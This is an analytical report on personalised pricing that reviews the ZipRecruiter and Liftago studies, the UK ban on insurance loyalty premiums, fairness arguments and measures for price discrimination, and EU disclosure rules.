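The first ZipRecruiter experiment ran from 28 August to 29 September 2015 and supplied the data for the demand model described earlier. Dubé and Misra studied small employers, typically with fewer than 50 staff, who had reached the site's payment page for the first time. ZipRecruiter normally charged such employers $99 a month. Each of the 7,867 employers saw either that price or one of nine others between $19 and $399.

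When the price quadrupled from $99 to $399, the share of employers who subscribed fell by just over half, from 24% to 11%. At $199, 18% subscribed. Serving an extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the extra revenue is nearly all profit. The $399 price brought in about $44 per employer who saw it, compared with $24 at $99. Employers who paid more cancelled sooner, but counting four months of revenue instead of one hardly changed the ranking of the prices.

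The model put the best uniform price at $327, which would earn 55% more than the old $99. Personal prices would earn 86% more than the old price and 19% more than $327. These are averages per employer who sees a price, whether or not they subscribe:

| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who subscribe | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
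| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices, at most $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

To check the model, Dubé and Misra ran a second experiment on new customers between 27 October and 17 November. ZipRecruiter randomly charged 5,315 small employers $99, $249 or a personal price, which it capped at $499 and rounded down to end in a nine. The $99 group brought in $22.57 per employer, the $249 group $37.79, and the personal-price group $41.59. The model's predictions for the last two groups were within 60 cents of these figures.

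The experiment leaves little doubt that ZipRecruiter could have earned more by charging more than $99. The 10% advantage of personal prices over a uniform $249 is less certain, since a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the two earned the same. ZipRecruiter never charged $327, the estimated best uniform price, because its managers thought customers would accept $249 more easily. The often-quoted 19% gain over that best uniform price is therefore a prediction, and it relies on prices far above any that the company tried.

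Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there until at least May 2021. This suggests that it did not adopt personalized prices, although they had earned more in the test.

### How most customers can gain while customers as a whole lose

Under the model's personal prices, 63% of employers would pay less than $327, but average consumer surplus would fall by 25%. Customers would lose about $24 each on average, roughly three times the seller's gain.

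Two made-up employers show how this can happen. The first has a 15% chance of subscribing at $327 and a 20% chance at its personal price of $250. Because it usually doesn't subscribe at either price, the cut is worth only about $13 to it on average. The second has a 58% chance of subscribing at $327 and a 33% chance at its personal price of $1,000. The increase costs it about $306 on average. It would take the gains of 23 employers like the first to offset the loss of one like the second.

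The $499 cap removes most of the harm because it protects employers like the second one. With the cap, employers lose only 2% of their surplus, or $1.94 each, which is less than the seller's gain of $3.20 per employer. Other sellers might not set a cap.

The surplus figures are much less certain than the revenue figures. An average surplus of $95 when only 12% of employers subscribe at $327 means that the average subscriber gets about $800 of value beyond the price. This implies that subscribers would be willing to pay about $1,100 a month on average, but nobody in the first experiment saw a price above $399. When Dubé and Misra repeated the analysis with neural networks, total surplus still fell under personal prices and most employers still gained, but these results also relied on extrapolation above $399.

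The result depends just as much on which single price the personal prices are compared with. Every personal price was above the $99 that employers used to pay, and the median was $277, so at least half of the employers in the first sample would have paid more than the $249 that ZipRecruiter went on to charge. Capped personal prices reduce consumer surplus by 11% compared with $249. The finding that most customers benefit holds only in comparison with $327, a price ZipRecruiter might have charged if it had fully maximised profit.

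The employers most likely to gain were small companies hiring part-time staff, while those offering full-time jobs with good benefits tended to lose. Dubé and Misra also calculated averages that give more weight to customers with little surplus. Compared with a uniform price of $327, uncapped personal prices raised one of these averages by 1% and another by 39%. But customers with little surplus may not be poor, since a wealthy firm that hardly needs to hire also gets little value from ZipRecruiter.

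Restricting the seller's data did not reliably help customers. Dubé and Misra sorted the employers' details into six groups, such as location and job benefits, and tried 62 combinations. Every combination left customers with less total surplus than the uniform price did, and the best preserved 87% of the uniform-price surplus. Customers lost almost $1 more when prices were based on benefits alone than when they were also based on the type of company and the number of vacancies.

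People on both sides of the policy debate describe only some of these findings. CCIA cites the experiment to argue that sellers' data are imperfect, and says that personalised pricing works much like a discount for price-sensitive shoppers, who are often poorer. The discount claim fits the finding that 63% of buyers would pay less than $327, but not the 25% fall in total surplus. The buyers were firms, so the experiment can't show whether poorer shoppers gain.

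The Sling, a website about competition policy, argues that only companies gain from personalised pricing, because they charge each customer the most that customer would pay. That describes perfect price discrimination. Even with a model that used all its data, ZipRecruiter would earn only 30% of the profit it could make if it knew exactly what each employer would pay, and most employers would still pay less than their maximum.

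### Auctioned cab rides in Prague

Ride-hailing apps normally show a passenger one fare at a time, so it is hard to tell what the passenger would have paid for a faster car. The Czech app Liftago instead typically asked four nearby drivers for offers when a passenger requested a ride. The passenger saw each offer's price, waiting time, car and driver rating, and chose one or none.

A passenger who pays $10 for a car in four minutes instead of $9 for one in ten values the six minutes saved at $1 or more, which is at least $10 an hour. A single choice gives only a minimum, and the passenger may have preferred the car itself. With enough choices, a statistical model can separate the effect of the wait from that of the car and estimate each person's value of time.

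*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1.9 million requests from 113,916 passengers between September 2016 and June 2018. That is about 17 requests per passenger, so the estimate for an occasional user depends heavily on how other passengers behaved. Drivers may also have bid more when demand was high, which would distort the estimates as the hotel's festival prices did. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that some drivers consistently bid more than others and that the app picked drivers by distance.

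Passengers valued their time at about $14 an hour on average. The quarter who valued it most put it about 3.5 times higher than the quarter who valued it least. Most of this variation was between people rather than between times of day or parts of the city, so data on a passenger's past choices would help an app estimate how much they value their time in a way that the details of the trip couldn't.

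The researchers then simulated what would happen if Liftago set fares itself on the busiest route between 7 pm and midnight. They compared three systems. In the first, which Liftago used at the time, drivers set the prices and the app took 10%. In the second, the app sets both the fare and the driver's pay, and treats all passengers alike. In the third, the app still sets both, but uses its estimates of how strongly each passenger responds to price and waiting time.

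| | Drivers' bids | Same rule for all passengers | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that become rides | 63% | 47% | 51% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 |
| Platform's profit | $0.42m | $1.17m | $1.26m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.09m | $0.26m | $0.29m |
| Passengers' surplus | $1.11m | $0.74m | $0.72m |
| Total | $2.62m | $2.17m | $2.28m |

Once the app controls the fares, adding personal data reduces passengers' surplus by a little over 2%. The platform's profit rises by about 8% and the drivers' by 13%, because lower fares for price-sensitive passengers bring in more rides. As at ZipRecruiter, most customers (62.5%) gain, but customers as a whole lose. Surplus nearly triples for the passengers most sensitive to both price and waiting, and halves for those least sensitive to both.

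Compared with Liftago's actual auctions, personalised prices cut passengers' surplus by 35% and drivers' profit by 73%. Almost all of this harm comes from the app setting fares itself, which requires no personal data. The 5% rise in total surplus from personalisation therefore matters for an app that already sets its own fares, as most large ones do, but it would not justify replacing Liftago's auctions.

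Buchholz and colleagues also simulated an app that charges more for cars that arrive sooner but treats all passengers alike. Passengers did slightly better than under any other system in which the app set the fares. The platform earned only 0.7% more than with the second system, so it would have reason to prefer personal prices.

The simulation leaves out the possibility that passengers would start choosing slower cars to keep their later fares down.

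### Britain bans the loyalty premium in insurance

British insurers used to raise home and motor premiums year after year for customers who renewed, a practice called price walking. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, found that about six million customers were losing out because they did not shop around. It estimated that they would save around £1.2 billion a year, or about £200 each, if they paid the average premium for their risk (Insurance Age, *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*).

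Since 1 January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer equivalent new ones. PwC's *The loyalty penalty ban* (2023) explains that this applies to customers with the same risk who buy through the same sales channel, and that insurers can't avoid the rule by giving shopping vouchers only to new customers. Insurers can still charge a customer more if that customer's risk goes up.

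In 2025, four of the FCA's economists evaluated the ban. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, used a sample of about 10% of customers from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, from the start of 2019 to March 2024. The average prices, without adjusting for inflation, were:

| | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
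| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers shrank from £95 to £49. New customers lost many of their discounts, while existing customers paid about the same, which was less after inflation.

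Existing motor customers were already paying less than new ones before the ban, but long-standing customers are much cheaper to insure on average, so they should have been paying a lot less. To allow for this, Chan and colleagues compared insurers' margins, the share of each price left after expected claims. Before the ban, margins rose steeply the longer a customer had stayed, but afterwards they rose much less. The FCA's supervisors looked into some of the remaining differences and mostly found pricing errors or explanations that the rules allow.

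### Did the ban lower prices overall?

Average premiums fell by 6% to 12%, depending on the type of insurance, in the first quarter of the ban. They then rose, particularly for cars, as repairs became more expensive. The period before the ban also included the Covid lockdowns, when people drove less and made fewer claims. Simply comparing prices before and after the ban therefore can't isolate its effect.

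The ban applied to every insurer, so Chan and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. They measured how steeply margins rose with loyalty before 2022 in each group of similar policies sold by the same insurer in the same way. If the ban changed prices, it should have changed them most where the loyalty premium had been largest.

The ban lowered the average price of motor insurance by an estimated £6.63 per policy, with a likely range of £0.68 to £12.59. That is a little over 1% of the average premium, or about £185 million a year across 27.9 million policies. The central estimate of the savings over ten years is £1.6 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £4.2 billion for home and motor together.

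Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the ban on average home insurance prices. However, new customers paid more and existing ones paid less after inflation. The ban may mostly have moved money between customers, or the method may have missed a small change in the average. The method would also miss any change that affected all insurers equally, for example if the ban made the whole market more or less competitive.

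In the poaching model of two competing sellers, a ban like this would leave customers slightly worse off, because it stops each seller from making cheap offers to the other's customers. The motor insurance result suggests that customers gained instead, which fits better with customers rarely looking for another insurer. But the estimate's lower limit is 68 pence, so it isn't strong evidence for one explanation over the other.

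The evaluation found mixed effects on quality. Claims payouts stayed stable and cover limits in home insurance mostly increased, but the compulsory excess, the part of each claim that the customer must pay, rose in motor insurance. A price cut of £6.63 would be worth less to a driver who now pays more towards each claim. After the ban, newer customers became more likely to leave their insurers and long-standing ones less likely, as the FCA had expected.

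Chan and colleagues couldn't tell what kinds of people gained or lost. The customers who used to pay a loyalty premium may have been vulnerable people who found it hard to shop around, or wealthy people who didn't bother. The newcomers who lost their discounts may have been careful shoppers or people short of money.

### Other evidence on the ban

The FCA was evaluating its own rule, so other accounts are a useful check. According to PwC, many large insurers said in 2022 that their profits in motor or home insurance were flat or lower than forecast, and partly blamed the ban. This fits with the loyalty premium having been profitable, but repair costs were also rising, and companies have an interest in blaming a regulator. The insurer LV=, disputing findings by the consumer group Which?, told Insurance Times that most of its car and home customers were seeing their prices fall, but it offered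 only a statement about its own customers.

A theoretical paper by Fu and colleagues suggests that rules on fair pricing can work in highly competitive markets but may raise prices elsewhere, according to Insurance Business' *Banning loyalty penalties in insurance could backfire, expert warns*. Since the ban, price comparison websites have accounted for about two-thirds of the motor policies in the FCA's sample and 39% of the home policies. This difference may be one reason why only motor prices clearly fell, but the FCA did not test that explanation.

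Insurers may also find ways around the ban. In brand cycling, a company launches a cheap brand to attract new customers, raises its prices for everyone once enough have joined, and then moves on to another brand. Everyone who buys from a given brand at a given moment gets the same price, but loyal customers still end up paying more. A company can also sell a cheaper "bronze" version to newcomers and rename its existing policy "silver". The comparison site Go.Compare said that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the ban. Insurers might have been avoiding the rule, or responding to customers who wanted cheaper insurance as living costs rose.

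The ban also doesn't cover most other personalised pricing. Fairer Finance's *Insurance industry's data-driven pricing model faces public backlash* reports that insurers use up to 400 pieces of data to price home and car policies, including the customer's email provider and the time of day they apply. It argues that most of these have no obvious link to risk. An insurer that can't charge customers more for staying could use such data to guess who is likely to stay, as long as it charges equivalent new customers the same.

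### Comparing the three studies

| | Employers | Taxi passengers | Insurance customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Dubé and Misra | Buchholz and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
| Main data | Random prices at one company | Choices between drivers' offers | Policy records from many insurers |
| Did customers really pay the personalised prices? | Yes, for three weeks | No | Yes, until the ban |
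| Main comparison | Best uniform price | Same pricing rule for all passengers | Insurers that had charged loyal customers more or less extra |
| Whose gains and losses | Employers and ZipRecruiter | Passengers, drivers and the platform | Customers, through the prices they paid |

The ZipRecruiter study has the strongest evidence on profit because the company charged customers randomly assigned prices, whereas Shiller's Netflix estimates came from a simulation. The insurance study is the best guide to how a rule can affect a whole market, but it measures prices, not how much customers valued their policies. Only the taxi study includes the people who supply the service.

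None of the studies measures the effect on rich and poor households separately or tests what happens when several sellers personalise their prices and compete for the same customers. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from rivals, and the taxi simulation keeps passengers' alternatives fixed.

The studies also don't cover an ordinary online shop, where customers can compare prices with friends. Employers had to fill in a registration form to see ZipRecruiter's price, so few would have known that others saw different ones. Dubé and Misra warn that customers who found out might become more sensitive to price, and that this could be a bigger problem in consumer markets. The experiment lasted only three weeks and the price differences were hidden, so it can't show how much of the extra profit would remain if customers learned of them.

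## Fairness: the arguments and the measures

Most people dislike personalised pricing when it is described to them. This matters to sellers because customers who feel cheated may leave, but dislike alone doesn't show that the practice is unfair. The main objections rest on different premises, and some apply only to certain personalised prices.

### What people find acceptable

For *Does everyone have a price?* (2019), Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed two representative samples of Dutch adults. In April 2016 they described personalised prices to 1,233 people, without using the word "discrimination". More than 80% called this unfair and unacceptable to some degree, and over 72% leaned towards a ban. When the question described a discount based on online behaviour, about 65% still found it unacceptable, whether the discount went to them or to others. But 57% said they had never come across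 such prices, so many respondents were reacting to a two-sentence description.

In November, 1,202 people rated 15 practices from 1 to 7. The table shows the percentage who found each practice acceptable (6 or 7) minus the percentage who found it unacceptable (1 or 2).

| Practice | Net score |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty-card holders | +32 |
| Student discount | +27 |
| Market trader asks people who look poor for less | −22 |
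| Holiday cottages cost more in school holidays | −25 |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains, with plenty in stock | −47 |
| Supermarket charges more where its rent is high | −48 |
| Airline raises fares as seats run out | −56 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 |

Only 2% found the Apple surcharge on hotels acceptable. Some of the gap between the surcharge and the loyalty card may come from the wording, because the card question mentioned only a discount and the hotel question mentioned a higher price. Fifteen examples are too few to tell how much the wording mattered. Richer people were more accepting, although they could expect to pay the higher prices. They may have been setting self-interest aside, or they may care less about a few euros.

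There is weaker evidence that people mind a price set for them alone more than a price set for their whole group. In one experiment, 91 students at a European university imagined buying a film online and then learning that a friend had paid €3 less. Those with an individual price rated its fairness at 2.5 out of 7 on average, against 3.1 for those whose price applied to everyone living in their country. A second experiment, with 257 people, found a smaller gap in the same direction (2.7 against 3.0), which came mainly from people with strong privacy concerns. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as either of these about 8% of the time. People with an individual price also learned that both of their friends had paid less, while people with a group price were not alone in paying more, which may have made the price seem less unfair.

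### How existing customers react

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Consumers' Perceived Betrayal*, asked 310 students to look up a Beijing hotel room on the Chinese app Meituan at the same time as a researcher with a brand-new account. The researcher's price was 1,863 yuan, and the students' prices differed from it by an average of 227 yuan, or 12%. Students with an above-average gap scored 5.4 out of 7 for feeling betrayed, compared with 4.2 for the rest. A second study repeated the comparison with 386 students and a takeaway order that cost the new account 78 yuan. The price gap had less effect on students who found the app easy to use.

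These studies have serious limits. Wu and colleagues sorted students by the prices they happened to see, so heavy users may have ended up in one group. Before answering the questions about betrayal, the students rated statements that Meituan discriminates against repeat customers and seriously harms their interests, which probably made them angrier. The new account may have had a welcome discount. Wu and colleagues argue that larger price gaps cause a sense of betrayal because they feel less fair, but in their first study the students with larger gaps rated their prices as slightly fairer (2.7 against 2.3). Unless the labels are swapped, this contradicts their explanation.

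Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ripping off regular consumers?*, analysed responses from 597 consumers and linked price discrimination to a lower opinion of the platform's ethics, which was in turn linked to less loyalty. The link was strongest among people who were sensitive to price or had trusted the platform at first. Some of the causation could run the other way, because customers who already distrust a platform may be quicker to suspect it of overcharging.

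*Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* (Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment by Anderson and Simester with more than 50,000 customers, who bought less often after finding out that the same retailer had sold the product to others for less. In *Seeking the perfect price*, Hufnagel, Schwaiger and Weritz (2022) found in three online experiments that even customers who get the lower price may react badly.

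### The reference price

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, used telephone surveys to work out the rules people use to judge whether prices are fair. In their account, people compare a price with a reference, often the last price in their dealings with the firm. They feel entitled to that price, and they accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. They therefore think a firm may raise prices to protect that profit and need not cut them when its costs fall, but they consider it unfair to raise prices just because customers want the item more.

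Pricing by willingness to pay fails this test almost by definition, because the extra charge does not reflect any extra cost. A returning customer's reference price may be what they paid last time or what a new customer pays today, and a price that includes a returning-customer premium can exceed both. The account also explains why discounts are more popular than surcharges. If students pay €8 and everyone else pays €10, people whose reference price is €10 see a discount for students, while those whose reference price is €8 see a surcharge on everyone else.

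The Dutch results fit this account only in part. People disliked the umbrella seller who profits from rain, as it predicts, but they disliked the supermarket with a high rent to cover just as much. Kahneman and colleagues also expected that terms which seem unfair at first can in time become the reference for judging fairness. Yet after decades of expensive school-holiday cottages and fares that rise as planes fill up, people still object to both.

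### Secrecy

The account describes what people think is fair, and they could be mistaken. The argument that secret personalised prices really are unfair is that customers protect themselves by looking elsewhere, waiting or refusing to buy, and they need some idea of whether a price is unusual to know when this is worth the trouble. A seller that personalises prices without saying so takes that knowledge away, and so wrongs its customers even if the price itself would be acceptable. In the Leiden University article, Heidary contrasts this with a sign on a shop counter listing different prices for different customers. Everyone can read the sign and decide whether the difference is fair, whereas an online shopper doesn't know what others pay or what information determined the price. Mazrekaj and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Steinberg, that personalised pricing makes shopping around unreasonably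 burdensome.

The best reply is that customers see the price before they pay and can refuse it. Shops also keep their profit margins secret, and few people think this wrongs anyone. Price-comparison software could also make shopping around easy again.

This reply works only if the secrecy itself does no harm. *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (2021) finds that hiding prices makes customers less concerned about paying more than their peers, which lets sellers charge more. This effect is limited because customers then focus more on how the gains are split between them and the seller. A shop's secret margin doesn't work in this way, so the objection holds against concealment but not against a seller that publishes its pricing rule. Heidary doubts that disclosure would solve the problem, since irrelevant information can overwhelm shoppers.

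### Exploiting need or inattention

Willingness to pay rises when people are desperate, rushed or mistaken. If it is wrong to charge someone more because they are in a worse position, pricing by willingness to pay is wrong in those cases. Coker and Izaret (2020), in *Progressive Pricing*, cite an example from John Locke in which a ship that has lost all its anchors meets another with one to spare. Locke thought the captain with the spare should charge no more for it than she would charge a ship that was not in distress.

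Sellers can profit from customers' mistakes as much as from their distress. Suppose someone expects to visit a gym ten times a month and values each visit at $10. They would pay up to $100 a month, but they will go only four times and get $40 of value. At a uniform price of $50 they lose $10 a month, and at a personal price of $90 they lose $50. The legal scholar Bar-Gill argues that when willingness to pay includes such errors, price discrimination hurts consumers and may also make the market less efficient.

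Coker and Izaret accept that exploitation is wrong but treat it as a separate limit on pricing. They argue that a rule against price gouging would deal with it and still allow other personalised prices. A uniform price can be exploitative too. After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, Uber's surge fares rose because so many people needed rides, and the company later refunded passengers from around the area.

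A seller would find this limit hard to follow, because a demand model can estimate what a customer would accept without identifying the reason. It may give the same price to a keen collector and to a parent who needs the item tonight. The seller could leave out data that suggest urgency, but other data may carry the same information. A maximum price, like the one ZipRecruiter used in its second experiment, is a more practical safeguard because it protects people whatever their reason for paying.

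### Treating equals unequally

After Amazon's DVD tests, the economist Paul Krugman called such pricing unfair because "some people pay more just because of who they are". The argument is that a seller should treat like customers alike. Two people who want the same item at the same moment and cost the same to serve should pay the same, because nothing else about them should matter to the sale.

The business ethicist Marcoux argues that equal prices don't treat people equally in every respect. At a price of $5, a buyer who values an item at $10 gains $5, while a buyer who values it at $5 gains nothing. If fairness means equal gains, it requires unequal prices. A uniform price isn't procedurally fairer either, because a seller can apply the rule "charge everyone their maximum" as consistently as "charge everyone $5".

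Another ethicist, Elegido, denies that sellers owe customers equal treatment. In his example, a tired traveller takes a hotel room for $300 on a rainy night and hears at breakfast that another guest booked online for $80. Elegido considers $300 fair if a substantial portion of guests pay it, and says the other guest got a bargain. A $500 charge to a single guest would be suspect. His defence of price discrimination therefore supports prices for large groups better than individual prices. Coker and Izaret reject the condition that a substantial portion of customers pay the same price, because a rule such as "half of each person's willingness to pay" could give every customer a different price.

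Marcoux shows that equal prices are only one kind of equality. But charging everyone their maximum makes buyers' gains equal only by reducing them all to zero, and a seller that wants profit has no reason to aim for equal gains above zero. Public opinion doesn't settle whether the practice is fair, though it suggests that people object on principle. In a 2005 American survey by Turow, Feldman and Meltzer, 72% rejected the idea that a shop could charge them less than others because it was more eager to keep them as customers.

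### Breaking a promise to loyal customers

A loyalty scheme offers customers better terms for doing most of their shopping in one place, and those who accept stop looking elsewhere. If the seller then uses their purchase records to charge them more than it charges a new customer, it breaks its side of the bargain and takes advantage of the reliance it encouraged.

The seller can reply that it kept a narrower promise, such as 10% off the list price and free delivery. A newcomer's welcome coupon works once, and long-standing members had their own chance to use one. In the earlier example of a $99 membership, the member paid less in total from the tenth order onwards.

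That is a good answer to complaints about welcome coupons. It fails when a seller keeps withholding discounts from people because they are loyal, since they would be better off buying less often. It also fails when a seller breaks an explicit promise, like the discounts Ctrip advertised to diamond members.

In the film experiment, 257 participants rated prices based on purchase history as fairer than prices based on location (3.1 against 2.6). But frequent buyers in those stories paid less, so the result suggests that people tolerate rewards for loyalty. It doesn't show how they would judge higher prices for frequent buyers.

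### The case that personal prices are progressive

Coker and Izaret, who worked at Boston Consulting Group, argue that charging people more when they are willing to pay more is better than charging everyone the same price. Rich people tend to be willing to pay more, and a dollar matters less to them than to poor people. Personal prices can therefore have the rich pay more and the poor pay less without costing the seller anything.

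In one example, Alice earns $25,000 a month and Bob earns $2,500, and both subscribe to a business journal. The benefit of income is measured as its natural logarithm, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The journal is worth 0.1 units of wellbeing to Alice, who needs it for work, and 0.05 to Bob. The seller gets $40 either way.

| Net gain in wellbeing | $20 each | Alice $35, Bob $5 |
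|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.0992 | 0.0986 |
| Bob | 0.0420 | 0.0480 |
| Total | 0.1412 | 0.1466 |

The personal prices give a higher total, a smaller gap and a better outcome for the person who gains least. They also do better on a measure that gives more weight to gains for people with lower wellbeing.

The example works because it holds the seller's revenue at $40. On these assumptions, Alice would pay up to about $2,379 a month and Bob up to $122. Coker and Izaret suggest charging half of willingness to pay, so Alice would pay $1,190 and Bob $61. Bob's price would be three times the uniform price of $20, so he would lose from the rule even though he gains from the $5 price in the example.

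A stronger part of their case concerns products that could not cover their costs at a uniform price. Suppose software costs $100,000 to develop and $1 per copy to supply. It would sell 2,500 copies at $30, 5,000 at $10, 10,000 at $5 or 20,000 at $1. The best uniform price is $30, which brings in $72,500 after supply costs and doesn't cover development. If the seller can charge each group $30, $10 or $5 according to what it will pay, it brings in $115,000 after supply costs, and 10,000 people get software that otherwise wouldn't be made.

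### A loyal customer who is poor

The progressive argument assumes that the customer who pays more is richer. Suppose Dana earns $2,500 a month, has no car and orders from a delivery app every week. The app is worth 0.1 units of wellbeing to her. Erik earns $25,000 a month, has a car and uses the app only now and then, so it is worth 0.005 units to him. By the same formula, Dana would pay up to $238 and Erik up to $125. The seller charges Dana $35 and Erik $5 instead of charging each of them $20.

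Dana's net gain falls from 0.0920 to 0.0859, while Erik's rises from 0.0042 to 0.0048. The total falls, and it falls further if Dana's gains are given more weight because she is worse off. The prices would still pass Coker and Izaret's other two tests, which count only gains from the purchase. Erik gains less from the app than Dana does, so he counts as the worse-off person. If the tests counted people's whole wellbeing, the prices would fail them too.

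In simulations by Mazrekaj and colleagues where the poorer buyer was keener, personal prices again reduced total wellbeing. But a poor customer who is keener isn't necessarily willing to pay more. If Erik's income is ten times Dana's, the app has to be worth about ten times as much to her as to him before she would pay more. This is most likely when the poor customer has few alternatives, as with the Staples shoppers who lived far from a rival's shop. A seller can also charge Dana more by mistake, if it sees her weekly orders but not her income and takes frequent use as a sign that she can afford more.

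Mazrekaj and colleagues also add annoyance at unfair treatment and at surveillance to the journal example. If each reduces a customer's benefit by 5%, and Alice feels both but Bob only the second, the total under personal prices falls to 0.1341, below the 0.1412 at $20 each. A loss of 2.2% from each would cancel the advantage of personal prices. Bob would still do better than at the uniform price. Whether such feelings should count is debatable. They do make people worse off, but counting them means that personalised prices are wrong partly because people believe they are wrong.

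### Four measures and one example

To check a whole pricing system for fairness, researchers usually compare groups of customers. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study four measures:

- Equal price means that both groups face the same price.
- Equal access means that the same share of each group buys.
- Equal surplus means that members of each group get the same consumer surplus on average.
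- Equal no-purchase valuation means that the people who go without value the item equally, on average, in both groups.

This example changes the earlier one by making the two groups the same size. Valuations are still spread evenly from $0 to $100 in group A and from $0 to $60 in group B, and the item still costs nothing to supply. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p*/100 of group A and 1 − *p*/60 of group B will buy. The most profitable separate prices are still $50 and $30, but the most profitable uniform price falls from $40 to $37.50. The last column shows the most profitable prices that give both groups equal surplus.

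| | Personal prices | Uniform price | Equal-surplus prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for A, for B | $50, $30 | $37.50, $37.50 | $55.64, $25.64 |
| Share who buy in A, in B | 50%, 50% | 62.5%, 37.5% | 44%, 57% |
| Average surplus in A, in B | $12.50, $7.50 | $19.53, $4.22 | $9.84, $9.84 |
| Average valuation of non-buyers in A, in B | $25, $15 | $18.75, $18.75 | $27.82, $12.82 |
| Average profit per person | $20.00 | $18.75 | $19.68 |

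Personal prices satisfy the access measure but fail the other three. The uniform price satisfies the price and no-purchase valuation measures, but it is too high for a quarter of the group B members who bought at $30. Equal surplus requires a larger price gap than the one that maximizes the seller's profit.

No choice of prices satisfies every measure. Equal prices give equal access only if *p*/100 equals *p*/60, so the item must be free, or if the price is so high that nobody buys. Even a free item would be worth $50 on average to group A and $30 to group B. The equal access under personal prices also depends on the numbers in the example. If the item cost $20 to supply, the best separate prices would be $60 and $40, and 40% of group A would buy but only 33% of group B.

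Prices that produce equal results across groups can still produce odd results for individuals. *Fair Price Discrimination* (2023) considers a rule that a buyer who values an item more should never get less surplus than one who values it less. The personal prices in the example break this rule. A group A member who values the item at $60 pays $50, for a surplus of $10, while a group B member who values it at $55 pays $30, for a surplus of $25. A uniform price always satisfies the rule.

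### Choosing a measure

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, prefer measures based on prices and purchases, because sellers and regulators can observe these but not the valuations on which surplus depends. They add that equal access matters most for goods with wider benefits, such as vaccines. Higher prices for people who can afford them can pay for lower prices for others, so personalised pricing may reach more people and still bring in more money.

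Fairness rules also differ in whether they make groups equal or help the group that does worst. In the example, equalizing surplus takes $2.66 from the average member of group A and gives $2.34 to the average member of group B. A rule that only required equality would also allow prices that made group A worse off and did nothing for group B. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) contrast such rules with ones that protect the worst-off, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. They liken Rawlsian rules to legal caps on what patients pay for insulin.

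Elmachtoub and colleagues also warn against the common machine-learning aim of making predictions equally accurate for both groups. If a model predicts group A better, a seller can equalise the errors by making its estimate for A worse. The seller can do this by overstating how strongly prices deter A's members, which leads to a lower price for them, or by understating it, which leads to a higher one.

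Equal price and equal access act directly on the outcome, and a seller can impose them when it estimates demand or when it sets prices. Elmachtoub and colleagues compared these two approaches using data on tick-borne encephalitis vaccination among people with higher and lower incomes. Imposing equal access when setting prices gave more profit and more consumer surplus than imposing it when estimating demand. The other measures involved a trade-off between profit and consumer surplus.

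### Proxies for protected traits

A seller can leave ethnicity, gender and other protected traits out of its data and still charge groups differently, because other data are linked to those traits. Kallus and Zhou recount that the tutoring company Princeton Review set prices by postal code, which led to higher prices for Asian customers. A seller can also charge groups differently without any customer data, by charging more for products marketed to one group. Kallus and Zhou cite a New York City study which found that women paid 7% more on average, with pink razors as an example.

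Suppose a seller charges $60 in one neighbourhood and $40 everywhere else, and 30% of group A live in that neighbourhood but only 10% of group B. The average price is $46 for group A and $42 for group B. Two people from the same neighbourhood always see the same price, so the seller treats people with the same profile alike, but the averages differ because a larger share of group A lives in the higher-priced neighbourhood.

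Removing the postal code from a pricing algorithm may not close a price gap between ethnic groups if delivery addresses, shops visited or browsing habits carry similar information. A seller that doesn't record ethnicity can't measure the gap directly, so a rule against collecting such data can make the gap harder to find.

The seller could close the gap by dropping the neighbourhood price, but would lose the profit from it. It could instead charge members of group A $4 less wherever they live, which would make the averages equal. But then two neighbours would pay different prices for the same item because of their ethnicity.

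## What the law allows in the United States, China and Europe

The European Union and New York State let sellers personalise prices if they tell the customer. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey ban some personalised prices but exempt many discounts, and China forbids price differences that are hidden or unreasonable.

This section compares the rules using two made-up sellers. One is the shop from the earlier example of membership tiers, where a $60 item costs a Gold member $57 and a new customer $46 because of a $20 welcome coupon. The other is a ride or grocery app that charges 10% more on iPhones.

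### The European notice

Since 28 May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when a price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Directive 2019/2161 added this duty to the Consumer Rights Directive. Its preamble mentions prices for categories of consumers as well as for individuals, and excludes dynamic prices that don't depend on who the customer is.

The seller doesn't have to reveal which data it used or whether the data raised or lowered the price, so a customer who sees the notice won't know whether to look elsewhere. With this notice, the shop could charge Gold members more than newcomers, and a hotel site could charge more on iPhones.

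The Consumer Rights Directive exempts passenger transport from most of its information duties, so a ride-hailing app probably wouldn't need to tell customers that a price is personalised. The rule doesn't cover taxi rides or air fares, two of the markets where people most often suspect personal prices.

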